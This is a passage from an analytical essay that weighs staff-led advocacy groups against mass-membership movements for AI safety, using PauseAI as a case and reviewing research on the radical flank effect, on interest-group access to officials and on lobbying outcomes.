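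Some supporters of mass membership expect an event to make strong rules possible, but only for a short time. A group cannot recruit chapters and train their leaders in a few weeks, so the capacity to use the moment "has to exist before the window opens". Citing Han, these supporters want each organizer to train others, so that growth does not depend on hiring.

PauseAI has also tried to guard against the capture that Leicht predicts. Its chapters run their own work, but they must accept a common charter and message, and the global organization can revoke their license to use the name. A small paid executive team that reports to a board has replaced a leadership group of about twenty. Senior volunteers and chapter leaders now give input through an advisory council. PauseAI calls this a federation, but the center has much more control than it has in the federations Skocpol admires. This is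 partly deliberate, because elected delegates who set the message could vote to change it.

Other supporters of an AI safety movement put coalitions first. They would send people to unions, churches and town halls, and work with anyone who fears that AI will concentrate wealth and power, even if extinction is not their main worry. They argue that moderation has already failed. In 2024 California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans, outside audits and whistleblower protections at large AI developers, but the industry still strongly opposed it and the governor vetoed it.

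Both plans depend on turning worried people into active members, which is the weakest step in the case. Da Rui and Fournes say that concern about AI is widespread and almost entirely unorganized, which they take to mean they have a lot of room to grow. But it could equally mean that the concern is hard to organize. One percent of American adults is now more than 2.5 million people, while PauseAI counts its supporters worldwide in the thousands.

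Past movements suggest that agreeing with a cause is a poor predictor of joining it. John McCarthy, a sociologist who co-developed the resource theory of movements, compared the two sides of the American abortion conflict. As Skocpol summarizes his work, more of the public leaned pro-choice, but the pro-life side had far more effect on legislation relative to its numbers because it could build on existing institutions and social networks, while its opponents relied heavily on direct mail. Da Rui and Fournes themselves cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organizing.

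The old federations could also attract people who had no interest in politics by offering them company or help when they fell ill. PauseAI mostly needs people who already care about one frightening subject. A coalition with unions or churches would avoid this problem by drawing on their members, but those members joined for other reasons and would bring their own priorities.

PauseAI may face this problem even without a coalition. In a comment on the post, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other AI risks or grievances. This is one organizer's impression, but it fits Leicht's prediction. The director added that the group focuses its core message to politicians and journalists on extinction. A politician who talks to the members may therefore hear about something else.

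## The case that each form needs the other

A third view is that staff-led groups and mass-membership movements do different jobs, so a cause does better with both. The arguments for each form mostly treat them as alternatives. Members can show a politician that her own voters care about an issue, and staff can give her a clause that deals with it. If this is right, it matters less that PauseAI's members worry about many things besides extinction, as long as someone has a workable draft ready when a legislator starts to listen.

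If Skocpol is right that staff-led groups grew at the expense of membership groups, it is hard to argue that the two need each other. Walker and colleagues tested whether this displacement occurred.

### Did groups without members replace groups with them?

Their data came from the public affairs section of the *Encyclopedia of Associations*, a directory of American national associations. That section contains most of the directory's advocacy groups. They traced 4,832 organizations through the editions published from 1968 to 2003, but analyzed foundings only from 1965 to 1997 because a new group takes about six years on average to appear in the directory. They classed a group as memberless if its entry mentioned no members and used a word such as "institute," "fund" or "project."

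The share of advocacy groups without members hardly changed. Groups with members always made up between 59 and 69 percent of the total, and the share without members was highest in 1968, before both kinds multiplied in the boom of the late 1970s and early 1980s. In an average year, about 118 groups formed, 39 of them without members.

Even with a steady share, memberless groups might have displaced membership groups that would otherwise have formed. Walker and colleagues tested this in three fields: peace, women's issues and human rights. They checked whether the number of memberless groups in one year predicted how many membership groups people founded the next year, and the reverse, controlling for congressional hearings, news coverage, federal grants to states and disposable income. Researchers call the relationship competition if more groups of one kind lead to fewer foundings of the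 other, and mutualism if they lead to more.

The results mostly supported mutualism. In peace and human rights, more memberless groups were followed by more new membership groups the next year. In all three fields, more membership groups were associated with more new memberless ones. Among women's groups, however, more memberless groups were associated with slightly fewer new membership groups, but only before 1978. Walker and colleagues attribute this to women's exclusion from law and public office. That exclusion would explain why there were few professional women's groups, but not why each one should have discouraged membership groups.

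The benefit also had a limit. The published coefficients imply that once there were about 88 membership groups, additional ones no longer encouraged new memberless peace groups to form. Beyond that point, the two kinds probably competed for the same money and attention.

One reason to think the two forms need each other is that many memberless groups exist to serve groups with members. The Industrial Areas Foundation helps people set up and run local community organizations. Another group employs canvassers who recruit members and donors for organizations such as the Sierra Club. Only about half of new memberless groups tried to influence government, so the Children's Defense Fund, which does, is less typical than its fame suggests.

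The evidence against displacement is stronger than the evidence for mutual help. Each of the three fields provided only 33 annual observations, and all three lean left. A common cause could also produce the same pattern as mutual help. Peace groups of both kinds multiplied around Ronald Reagan's inauguration in 1981, for example, and may have been reacting to his policies rather than to each other.

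Counting organizations also does not refute much of Skocpol's argument. A club with 300 members counts as much as a federation with a million. The typical memberless group had a budget of about $319,000, against $100,000 for a group of individual members, so equal numbers of each would not mean equal resources. Walker and colleagues accept that membership probably means less than it once did, although they found that the share of membership groups with chapters rose from about 21 percent in 1974 to over 40 percent in 1998. Staff-only groups do not seem to have crowded out membership groups in national advocacy after 1965, but managers could still have taken control within membership groups, and the old lodges and veterans' federations could have shrunk.

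### Attention from outside, text from inside

The two forms could help each other by working at different stages. Mass-membership movements make an issue urgent through protests and letters, and staff-led groups turn that urgency into legal text.

Some research on environmental protest fits this pattern. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) cites Susan Olzak and Sarah Soule's finding that more protest in the United States between 1961 and 1990 led to more congressional hearings on the environment. But they and others found that protest mattered much less once an issue was on the agenda. The review also cites Erik Johnson and colleagues' finding that movements influenced environmental policy most when protest and institutional advocacy worked side by side. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in the subject, but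 the finding that protest matters less later does not help its case. The finding about joint work is harder to interpret, because both kinds of advocates may be more active when a law is already likely.

Some AI campaigners cite the British movement against slavery as a model. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that abolitionists changed the public's mind "very quickly." Former slaves, lawyers, religious leaders and members of Parliament combined a campaign aimed at lawmakers with growing popular support. But changing the law took much longer. Campaigners formed their committee against the slave trade in 1787, Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and full abolition took about three more decades. People who expect AI to surpass humans within a few years can copy this division of labor, but it would have to work far faster.

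### The radical flank

A confrontational group can also change how people see moderate groups working on the same cause. The sociologist Herbert Haines named this the radical flank effect. It can help moderates by making them look reasonable by comparison, or hurt them through guilt by association.

Haines studied donations to seven major civil rights organizations from 1952 to 1970. Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022) recounts that donations grew roughly five- to sevenfold around the peak of radical action in the early 1960s, and that most of the new money came from white elites. Moderate groups such as the NAACP received more of it than radical ones such as the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. The donations show which groups donors preferred to fund, but the public and Congress may have had different views.

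Social Change Lab, a British nonprofit that studies protest movements, looked for the effect in public opinion. In 2022 it had the pollster YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent. Other events could have contributed to a rise that small, and greater support for an organization may not lead to a change in policy. Social Change Lab also saw some signs of polarization, and thought the effect might be strongest in large movements, where people can easily tell radicals from moderates.

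Other researchers have not found this benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports experiments in which reading about extreme protests lowered people's support for the activists, their willingness to join the movement and their support for policies such as a carbon tax, and did not help moderates. Two studies described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, found that disruption hurt the activists' image but not support for the wider movement. Joly likewise found in a survey experiment that people disliked obstruction but did not turn against the activists' goals.

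Participants in experiments like these usually read one description of a protest, while real audiences may hear about a campaign for weeks. *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (Streyczek, 2025) avoided this weakness by using the dates and places of real protests by Last Generation, a German group that blocked roads. It found that the protests themselves had no direct effect on environmental attitudes or support for the Green Party.

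The studies agree that people tend to dislike disruptive activists. They disagree about whether the rest of the movement gains or loses, and the effects seem small. The benefits have appeared only with nonviolent groups, and some evidence suggests that violence against people damages a cause. Initial public opinion may also matter. In Social Change Lab's *Expert survey on social movements and protest*, 69 percent of the 120 academics thought disruption was effective for issues that already had strong public support, but only 30 percent thought so for unpopular ones.

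### What Insulate Britain changed

Cathy Rogers, a research consultant with Social Change Lab, uses Insulate Britain to explain the radical flank effect to people interested in AI. In 2021 this small group blocked major roads to demand that the government insulate all social housing by 2025 and all homes by 2030. Most people disliked the tactic. According to Transformer, Social Change Lab nevertheless concluded from its research that the protests greatly raised the profile of home insulation, which let more moderate groups make progress and led to policy changes. In February 2022, however, Insulate Britain itself announced that it had "failed" (Goodwin 2022).

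A higher profile is a measure of attention, and the evidence that attention led to policy is mainly timing. *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation*, from the group's funder, the Climate Emergency Fund, points out that the Labour Party adopted home insulation as a core policy in April 2022 and that the government announced a £1 billion scheme that November. But energy prices were also very high at the time, and the UK government said the scheme aimed to cut energy use and bills, reduce fuel poverty and improve energy security. Both explanations could be partly right, since ministers looking for a way to cut bills may have chosen insulation more readily because it had been in the news. The sequence of events doesn't show whether they would have chosen it anyway.

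The scheme was also far smaller than what the protesters had wanted. It aimed to upgrade 300,000 homes by March 2026 but reached only 1,026 in six months, according to Renewable Energy Magazine (2023). Common Wealth's *A Plan for Places* recounts that the government said in December 2025 it would end the scheme, after a National Audit Office report linked it to poor workmanship. Disruptive protests by Insulate Britain and Extinction Rebellion had also helped prompt a policing bill with harsher penalties for nonviolent protesters, and the resulting law applies to moderate groups that organize marches too.

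Social Change Lab's broader 2022 review of protest outcomes needs similar caution. The lab deliberately chose unusually influential movements and said that most protest movements achieve little, so a campaigner who used the review to forecast a new movement's results would expect too much. One critic also called the conclusions overconfident and argued that people surveyed about protests may give the answers they think researchers want.

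### Do AI campaigners want the same thing?

In a 2025 report on AI, Social Change Lab described most advocacy in the field as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy." It argued that social movements may be particularly well suited to a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably, because they could press companies and officials to be as cautious as the public wants. The organization has some stake in this conclusion, since it has also sought funding, in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, to test messages that would get people to act.

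Social Change Lab's analysis in Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), suggests that the movement has far to go. It called AI protests so far "disparate and localized," and said that people's grievances were fragmented, no disaster had yet brought them together, and the cause had no widely recognized leader.

The lack of a shared demand may be a bigger obstacle. Rogers told Transformer that the climate movement can contain very different groups because they all want to slow and reverse global warming. She wondered whether people worried about AI could ever agree on a shared goal, and suggested that their groups might meet regularly to look for one. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, expected passionate people who misunderstand the situation to overwhelm an alliance with broader anti-AI groups. He cited the dispute over how much water data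 centers use as an example.

The radical flank effect depends heavily on a shared demand. Friends of the Earth could look moderate beside Just Stop Oil because both wanted less fossil fuel. A researcher who wants safety tests to prevent a catastrophe is not asking for a milder version of what a striking screenwriter wants. A studio can satisfy the writer with a contract that restricts AI scripts, and a company can satisfy residents who oppose a data center by building it in another county, but neither concession makes a safety law more likely.

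Advocates can use the attention a mass movement attracts, but that attention tends to stay on the movement's original subject. A hearing about a data center may give a safety researcher a chance to testify, but the resulting bill will probably be about electricity and water. Social Change Lab found that AI-enabled warfare is the AI risk that worries people most and is most likely to prompt protest, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates*. If so, advocates with a draft law on autonomous weapons would be best placed to benefit from a mass movement.

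AI safety advocates may also be blamed for radicals more easily than they are credited for being moderate. Few people can tell the groups apart, which is why Leicht fears association with fringe protest. After an alleged threat against OpenAI's San Francisco offices, PauseAI put out a statement condemning violence, even though it already barred its members from any illegal activity.

PauseAI US tries to unite people behind shared demands by asking them to agree on a remedy, even if their reasons differ. Felix de Simone, its organizing director, told Transformer that it welcomes people with any concern about AI if they support its proposed solutions. This could work for residents and safety researchers who want a halt to new data centers. It offers less to a writer whose work is already in a model's training data, because a pause on future models would leave that model in use.

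## Whom officials listen to

Movements and staff-led groups can divide the work only if officials want something from each. Political scientists usually describe access as an exchange, in which officials who are short of time and information listen to groups that bring them something useful.

In *Does group engagement with members constitute a ‘beneficial inefficiency’?*, Grömping and Halpin follow the political scientist Pieter Bouwen in sorting these access goods into two kinds. Expert knowledge includes such things as how an industry works or what a rule would cost, while political knowledge is about what a constituency needs and wants. In the invented fight over hiring software, the Institute offered expert knowledge in its draft text, and the League offered political knowledge in its 300 accounts from rejected applicants.

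Civil servants have to carry out detailed rules, often without enough specialists of their own, so according to the theory they will favor groups with expertise. Legislators have to represent people and face elections, so they should care more about what constituencies want.

The theory also gives membership groups a reason to accept being slow. A federation that has debated a position in its chapters and at its convention can tell a legislator what the whole membership will accept with more authority than a quicker group can. Grömping and Halpin call this a "beneficial inefficiency" and asked whether officials reward it, as Skocpol had predicted.

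Busy officials often cannot check the expertise that groups offer in exchange for access. Egerod, Rasmussen and van der Ploeg (2024), in *Revolving door benefits?*, explain that officials get around this by dealing repeatedly with lobbyists they know, who would lose their access if they gave misleading information. That should favor groups that keep the same staff in the capital for years, whoever pays them.

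### Meetings with the European Commission

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has said for decades that it wants to hear from representative groups. In *Prioritizing professionals*, Albareda (2020) checked whether such groups get more meetings. He combined a survey of interest groups with public records of meetings that Commissioners, members of their personal offices and the heads of the Commission's departments held between December 2014 and October 2017. He found 196 membership-based groups with at least one meeting. The groups in his main analysis averaged about eight meetings each, but one had 116.

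Albareda gave each group two scores from 0 to 3. For member involvement, a group got one point each for holding a general assembly, letting members take part in decisions on positions and strategy, and having local or regional chapters. For organizational capacity, it got one point each for having senior staff who controlled hiring and the budget, leaders who had influence over positions and strategy, and committees that specialized in particular tasks. A group could score high on both, and 37 percent of the groups had at least two points on each.

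He then used negative binomial regression, a method for counts in which most groups have a few meetings and a handful have dozens. The model accounted for each group's staff size, age, type and number of policy fields. It predicted about 2 meetings for a group with no capacity points and about 21 for a group with all three.

The standard errors on those predictions were 1.2 and 8.6. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of an estimate, so the 21 meetings could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 38. Most groups had capacity scores close to the average of 1.8, and few were near either end of the scale. A more realistic comparison is therefore between groups with one point and groups with two, for which the model implies a rise from 4 or 5 meetings to about 10.

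The predicted number of meetings fell from about 14 (standard error 8.0) for groups with no points for member involvement to about 6 (standard error 2.8) for groups with all three. The fall was not statistically significant, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that full involvement tripled a group's meetings.

The fall also depends on the choice of model. It comes from the most complicated of Albareda's five, which included both scores and a marker for groups that did well on both. The marker is built from the scores, so their effects are hard to separate. When he left out the capacity score and the marker, the coefficient for member involvement was close to zero (−0.010, standard error 0.215). The safest conclusion is that involving members made no visible difference, but only 107 groups had complete enough data for these models, so they could have missed a moderate effect in either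 direction.

Albareda also ran a check that included groups with no meetings. Groups with more capacity were more likely to have had at least one meeting, and member involvement again made no clear difference.

These results favor professional management, but they don't show that officials prefer groups without members. Albareda compared membership groups that gave their staff and leaders more or less freedom to act. He left out groups without members, even though they make up almost half of the groups with access to Commission officials, so the invented Institute would not have been in his sample.

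### Invitations from the Australian parliament

Grömping and Halpin surveyed national interest groups in Australia in 2015 and received 373 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 27 percent. They measured access by counting how often parliamentary committees invited each group to give evidence in person between 2010 and 2016. Three quarters of the groups received no invitations, and only about 3 percent received more than five.

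They asked five things about each group: whether it was a federation, what kind of members it had, how much those members took part in decisions, whether it had recently added branches or new ways to participate, and how much it cared about being visible to members. Instead of scoring groups on member involvement, they used cluster analysis, which puts groups with similar answers together, and settled on three clusters.

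The largest cluster contained 210 "branch-builders", most of which had a single national structure but had recently added branches or given members more chances to participate. Another 64 groups were federations. The remaining 54 were "staff-directed". A third of these said their members were not involved in decisions, but the label fits others loosely, since 28 percent said their members were very involved.

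For groups with average resources (about four full-time staff), the model predicted 0.36 invitations over six years for a federation and 0.09 for a staff-directed group.

Grömping and Halpin show the uncertainty around these predictions only on a chart, but they give standard errors for the model's coefficients. In the simpler of their two models, federations got about five times as many invitations as comparable staff-directed groups (coefficient 1.62, standard error 0.49), and branch-builders got nearly four times as many (coefficient 1.33, standard error 0.47). The advantage for federations is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though it could be as small as twofold or as large as thirteenfold.

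Their other model let the effect of extra staff vary by type of group. They conclude from it that extra staff help more in groups that engage their members. With about 55 employees, for example, the model predicted 1.66 invitations for a federation and 0.23 for a staff-directed group. The evidence for this pattern is reasonably clear for branch-builders but weak for federations, where the coefficient was 0.24 with a standard error of 0.20.

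When the analysis was repeated as a check, with written submissions to parliament in place of invitations, groups with engaged members still had an advantage. But any group can send a submission without being asked, so these groups may get more invitations partly because they approach parliament more often, and not only because committees value what they bring.

### Do bureaucrats want experts and legislators want members?

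The type of institution may well affect which groups officials listen to, but comparing the two studies provides only weak evidence that it does. Albareda raises the possibility, as do Grömping and Halpin. Commission officials met groups with professional structures, perhaps because these officials write technical proposals, while Australian legislators invited groups that could speak for a membership.

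Besides the institution, the studies differ in the political systems and kinds of groups they cover and in how they measure members' role. Albareda gave a group a point for having a general assembly, which the Australian measure did not include. An Australian federation with a professional national office might have scored well on both of Albareda's scales, in which case the groups that did best in the two places would be much alike. Albareda's officials also included Commissioners, the Commission's political heads, so not all of them were bureaucrats.

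A better test would compare the same groups' access to different kinds of officials. *Organizing Transmission Belts* (Albareda and Braun, 2019) came close to this within the Commission. Albareda and Braun took a random sample of 248 European associations and read their websites and bylaws. They measured access to civil servants by counting memberships of the Commission's expert groups, and access to politicians by counting meetings with Commissioners.

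Each additional specialist committee or department was associated with about 11 percent higher odds of sitting on an expert group and 5 percent higher odds of meeting a Commissioner. Only the first increase was statistically significant, as the theory predicts, but given the errors on both estimates, the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

The results on members fit the simple version of the theory less well. Some associations needed a consensus or a large majority to make decisions, so their leaders could not easily ignore part of the membership. These associations were more likely to sit on expert groups, and among associations that had met Commissioners, they had more meetings. Civil servants seemed to value agreement among members too, perhaps because a rule is easier to carry out when the people affected have accepted it. Only 18 percent of the associations had such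 requirements, so this result is based on a few dozen associations.

This finding is also hard to reconcile with Albareda's later finding that member involvement made no difference. Both studies concerned the Commission, so the type of institution cannot explain the disagreement, but differences in samples and measures probably do. A rule requiring consensus gives members real power over a group's position, whereas a general assembly may meet only once a year and have no effect on it.

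Most of the Australian federations were made up of organizations, so their success was not a victory for mass movements. The main members were companies and similar organizations in 38 percent of the federations, other associations in 36 percent, and individual people in only 27 percent. Individual membership was most common among the staff-directed groups, at 57 percent. A national body made up of state trade associations fits the profile of the successful groups better than a protest movement with chapters does. Citizen groups did get more than twice as many invitations as comparable business, professional and labor groups, so committees were not simply favoring industry.

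Neither study shows that a group's form caused its access. Officials may listen to a group because it has specialist committees, but a group that officials already consult also has good reason to set them up. Similarly, people and organizations may be keener to join a federation that parliament takes seriously. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to track whether groups receive more invitations after changing their structure.

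Given those limits, the two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers. Neither found that involving members clearly reduced access, and in both, groups with more staff got more access. Albareda's model predicted 9.8 meetings for groups that did well on both of his scores and 7.9 for the rest. The difference is too small to be statistically significant, but it favors combining the two forms. Membership groups that hire specialists do not seem to lose access to officials. There is much less evidence on whether foundation-funded groups with no members would do better or worse, because Albareda excluded such groups and the Australian study was designed around associations.

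### Former officials on the staff

A group can also try to gain access by hiring people who used to work in government. In *Revolving doors in Europe*, Belli and Stevens (2024) used a survey of interest groups in seven European countries. About a quarter of the groups employed people with experience in government agencies or party politics. The study measured access as the average frequency of contact with ministers, civil servants and legislators, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (at least weekly). Groups that employed such people had a predicted score of 2.58, compared with 2.42 for other groups.

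This small advantage depended on how crowded the field was. Former officials were associated with an increase of 0.20 points where about 50 groups were active in a policy area, but the advantage disappeared where 250 were active. Belli and Stevens suggest that busy fields attract more public attention, so officials there care more about what the public wants, which former officials have no special insight into. If they are right, former officials are most useful before an issue becomes popular, and a group that relies on them may see its advantage shrink as more people begin to care about its cause.

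Their survey cannot show whether hiring former officials produces access, since well-connected groups may find it easier to recruit them. Egerod and colleagues tested this better by tracking people who left the European Commission for lobbying jobs. They compared the change in the new employers' access after the hire with the change at organizations that had not made such a hire. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any fixed advantage the employers already had.

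Egerod and colleagues found only limited evidence that such hires increased access overall. They did find a short-lived increase in meetings about the broad legislative agenda, when officials can still change their plans. Lobbying firms that work for paying clients also gained access. The researchers argue that these firms have the weakest claim to represent anyone, so they would benefit most from hiring someone officials already know.

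Belli and Beyers (2024), in *The Revolving Door and Access to the European Commission*, found that the link between hiring former officials and meeting the Commission was strongest in professionalized groups, where staff and leaders dominate. The link did not depend on how much influence members had over positions and strategy. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a former official is more useful to a group whose staff are free to act on her advice.

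Belli (2024) reports in her doctoral thesis, *Exploring the Revolving Door Phenomenon Among European Interest Groups*, that groups mostly wanted to hire people who understood how policy is made, more than people with specialized knowledge of the policy area. A technology group that hires excellent engineers may still not know which official is about to make a decision, or when it will be too late to change that decision.

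### What politicians notice in a protest

People can protest without experienced staff or an invitation. Protest also shows politicians how many people care about an issue, who they are and what they want. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that a protest's power depends on worthiness (behaving respectably), unity (agreeing on a message), numbers (turning out a crowd) and commitment (being ready to come back).

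*Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave 2017) tested Tilly's idea on 269 national and regional politicians in Belgium, about 65 percent of those approached. Each politician watched two invented television news reports about a demonstration for a fairer and faster asylum system. The reports varied in four ways. The crowd was either about 500 people, fewer than expected, or over 5,000, more than expected. The protesters either shared one message or had several, either stayed calm or broke shop windows, and either had another protest planned or did not.

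After each report, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 the importance of the issue, their agreement with the protesters and their willingness to act, for example by taking a public stance or asking a question in parliament. A large crowd raised all three ratings by about 0.3 to 0.4 points, and unity had a similar effect. Calm behavior raised agreement by about 0.4 points but had no clear effect on the other two ratings. Commitment had no statistically significant effect on any rating. The standard errors were all about 0.1, so the effects of crowd size and unity are small but fairly certain.

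Politicians' existing views affected their willingness to act much more than the quality of the protest did. In the model, the most sympathetic type of politician scored 9.5 for willingness and the least sympathetic scored 2.2. The average score was 5.3 for a protest that did well on all four of Tilly's measures and 4.2 for one that did badly on all four. There was no sign that any type of politician responded more strongly than the others, so a good protest seems to nudge opponents about as much as allies.

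The result on unity is the most useful for organizers. In the divided version of the protest, some marchers called for peace in Syria, which hardly any Belgian politician would oppose. Politicians still rated the asylum issue as less important, and were less willing to act on it, than when the protest was united. AI campaigners who invite everyone with a complaint about the technology to the same march may draw a bigger crowd but lose some of the benefit because their message is confused.

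The experiment has some weaknesses. Politicians could say they would ask a question in parliament without having to ask it. Each politician also saw two reports that differed on every point, which may have drawn attention to the contrasts. And the large crowd was described as a surprise, so its effect may partly come from turnout exceeding expectations.

A newer experiment complicates the result on numbers. In *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, Leuschner (2024) asked 1,003 local politicians in Flanders and Brussels to imagine a protest about housing in their own municipality. The protest involved either 10 or 500 people. In some versions the protesters chanted peacefully, and in others some of them squatted in an abandoned house. They demanded either that an empty office be turned into affordable housing or, more generally, that the housing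 crisis be solved.

Peaceful protest made politicians more willing to listen, offer a meeting and raise the issue in their party. The specific demand made no clear difference. A larger crowd did not make politicians significantly more willing to listen or meet, but it made them more likely to discuss housing with party colleagues, less inclined to ignore the protest and more inclined to send the police.

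These findings contradict Wouters and Walgrave less than they seem to, because the earlier experiment did not cover meetings. In both studies, a large crowd made politicians more likely to take up the issue. Leuschner's results suggest that politicians may do so without talking to the people in the crowd, who then have little say over what is proposed in response.

Leuschner suspected that politicians respond mainly to protesters they see as their own voters. On average, the politicians guessed that 29 percent of the imaginary protesters had voted for them, and a bigger crowd did not clearly raise that guess. Left-wing politicians were as willing to listen to a protest with squatters as to a peaceful one, apparently because they thought those protesters were probably on their side. Politicians facing a real crowd also have to guess, but a group with local chapters can tell a politician how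 many of its members live in her district.

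## Whether lobbying or mass action changes policy

A group can meet often with officials, and a march can impress politicians, without any law changing. Three large American studies looked at results instead of access. None compares staff-led groups with membership groups, but each tests an assumption that one side of the argument tends to make.

### Whose preferences become policy?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page asked whose wishes US policy follows. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution ("average citizens") and people at the 90th percentile ("economic elites"). They also recorded the positions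 of 43 prominent interest groups.

Gilens and Page found that the views of average citizens, elites and interest groups each predicted policy when analyzed separately. They then put all three into a single regression, which estimates how closely each is linked to policy while holding the others constant. The coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while those for elites and interest groups changed little, from 0.81 to 0.76 and from 0.59 to 0.56 (results reprinted in Bashir 2015). Gilens and Page concluded that elites and business groups had substantial influence of their own, while average citizens and mass-based groups had little or none.

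If that is right, the case for mass membership is weak. But many have criticized the result, mostly because average citizens and elites wanted nearly the same things. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the middle-income and richer groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the richer group got its way 53 percent of the time and the middle-income group 47 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The richer group did have more success in getting new policies. The government adopted 37 percent of the changes that only the richer group favored and 26 percent of those that only the middle-income group favored.

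The political scientist Peter Enns had also stressed this overlap, in *Relative policy support and coincidental representation*. Gilens rightly replied, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, that getting what you want is different from having influence. An employee who shares her boss's tastes will like most of the boss's decisions without having made any of them. But when two groups agree this often, it is very hard to tell which of them the government is following.

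*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) shows that the answer depends heavily on method. Survey errors can make richer and poorer people's views look more alike than they are. Gilens and Page corrected for this, but Enns found that their result is very sensitive to the size of the correction, and nobody can know the right size. Gilens had also reached a similar result by a different method, using only proposals on which support in two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns argues that this restriction produced the result. Adoption became more likely as poorer people's support rose, both among the proposals that richer people liked more and among those that poorer people liked more. This pattern disappeared only when Gilens pooled the two sets, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

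One of the criticisms of Gilens and Page's method, made by Bashir, does not hold up. Bashir's simulation suggested that the method would often report almost no influence for average citizens even if they had plenty. But the simulation discarded about 95 percent of its artificial datasets, and those it kept were unrepresentative. Without that filter and a second flaw, the error occurs less than 1 percent of the time.

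The result on interest groups matters more for choosing a form of organization, but it is weaker than the headlines suggested. Bashir points out that business groups looked stronger than mass-based groups partly because the data included more of them. After Gilens and Page adjusted for the number of groups, the two types had roughly equal influence.

Enns reanalyzed the data, treating the public as a single group. His coefficients were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-based groups, with standard errors of 0.35 to 0.40. Moving from the strongest opposition in the data to the strongest support multiplied the odds of adoption by about 11 for business groups and about 3 for mass-based groups. The threefold increase suggests that mass-based groups had real influence, although some groups may have backed proposals that were likely to pass anyway.

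The label "mass-based" also indicates whom a group speaks for, but little about how it is run. The category includes labor unions, the National Rifle Association, the Christian Coalition and the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, some of which have large professional staffs. Foundation-funded charities without members have no category of their own. These data therefore cannot show whether the invented League would beat the invented Institute.

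Enns's findings give organizers a reason not to despair. In an exchange published as *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether the findings changed the political conclusion, since rich people still seem to rule. Enns agreed that the superrich probably have far more influence than other people. But the 90th percentile is a family income of about $155,000, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together, so the data don't measure billionaires' influence. They also don't show that policymakers ignore everyone else.

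### Does the better-funded side win?

Gilens and Page studied proposals that pollsters had chosen to ask about, whereas Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, studied issues that lobbyists were working on. Baumgartner's team picked organizations from federal disclosure reports, with busier ones more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the issue he or she had dealt with most recently. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing homes.

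Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about these issues, and followed each issue for about four years. They sorted the people and organizations involved into 214 "sides," each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together.

The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52 percent of issues, the side that gave more in campaign contributions on 47 percent, and the side with more members on 53 percent. None of these figures differs significantly from 50 percent. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

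Money may still help, but its effect is hard to measure. Well-funded groups often face other well-funded groups, and a strong push for change tends to bring out strong opponents. Rich and poor groups are also sometimes on the same side and so share the same result, which makes it hard for any study to separate what each contributed. When telephone companies wanted Congress to repeal a 3 percent tax on phone service, they paid for the whole campaign but recruited dozens of citizen groups, which had the public's trust, because, as one participant said, "you have to put a human face on this." The campaign failed. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually fight over drug prices, had more success when they jointly asked for money to buy medicine for uninsured patients, with each company contributing $5,000 and each activist group $500.

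The best predictor of success was whether a side was defending the existing policy. After four years, policy had not changed on about six in ten issues. An advocate of change has to get officials' attention, answer worries about cost and survive every stage of the process, while a defender can win by blocking the change at any one stage, or because nobody takes up the issue. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found that defenders also lobbied far less than challengers, which suggests that they often did not need to do much.

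The embargo on Cuba is an example. American farm groups wanted to sell food there and had allies in Congress, but Cuban-American voters in Florida opposed any help for the Castro government, and presidential candidates needed to win Florida. Farm-state legislators reintroduced their bill in every Congress from 2001 and never came close to passing it.

Baumgartner and colleagues note, however, that existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, so money may have shaped it years before the study began. Money may also help more in defending existing policy than in changing it. Policy changed on only one of the seven issues where defenders had a large advantage in resources. It changed on five of the twelve where challengers had a large advantage, which is about the average rate for all 98 issues. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they give little sign that outspending opponents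 helps challengers win a new law.

Over four years, significant policy changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. Lobbying lasted at least six years on 62 of the 98 issues. A group may therefore have to work for years without results and then be ready for a large change, which favors whichever form of organization can last.

Sides whose government allies included more committee leaders or senior department officials were also somewhat more likely to win, though no correlation exceeded 0.18. Staff who know these officials may be the best people to recruit them, but Baumgartner and colleagues did not test that.

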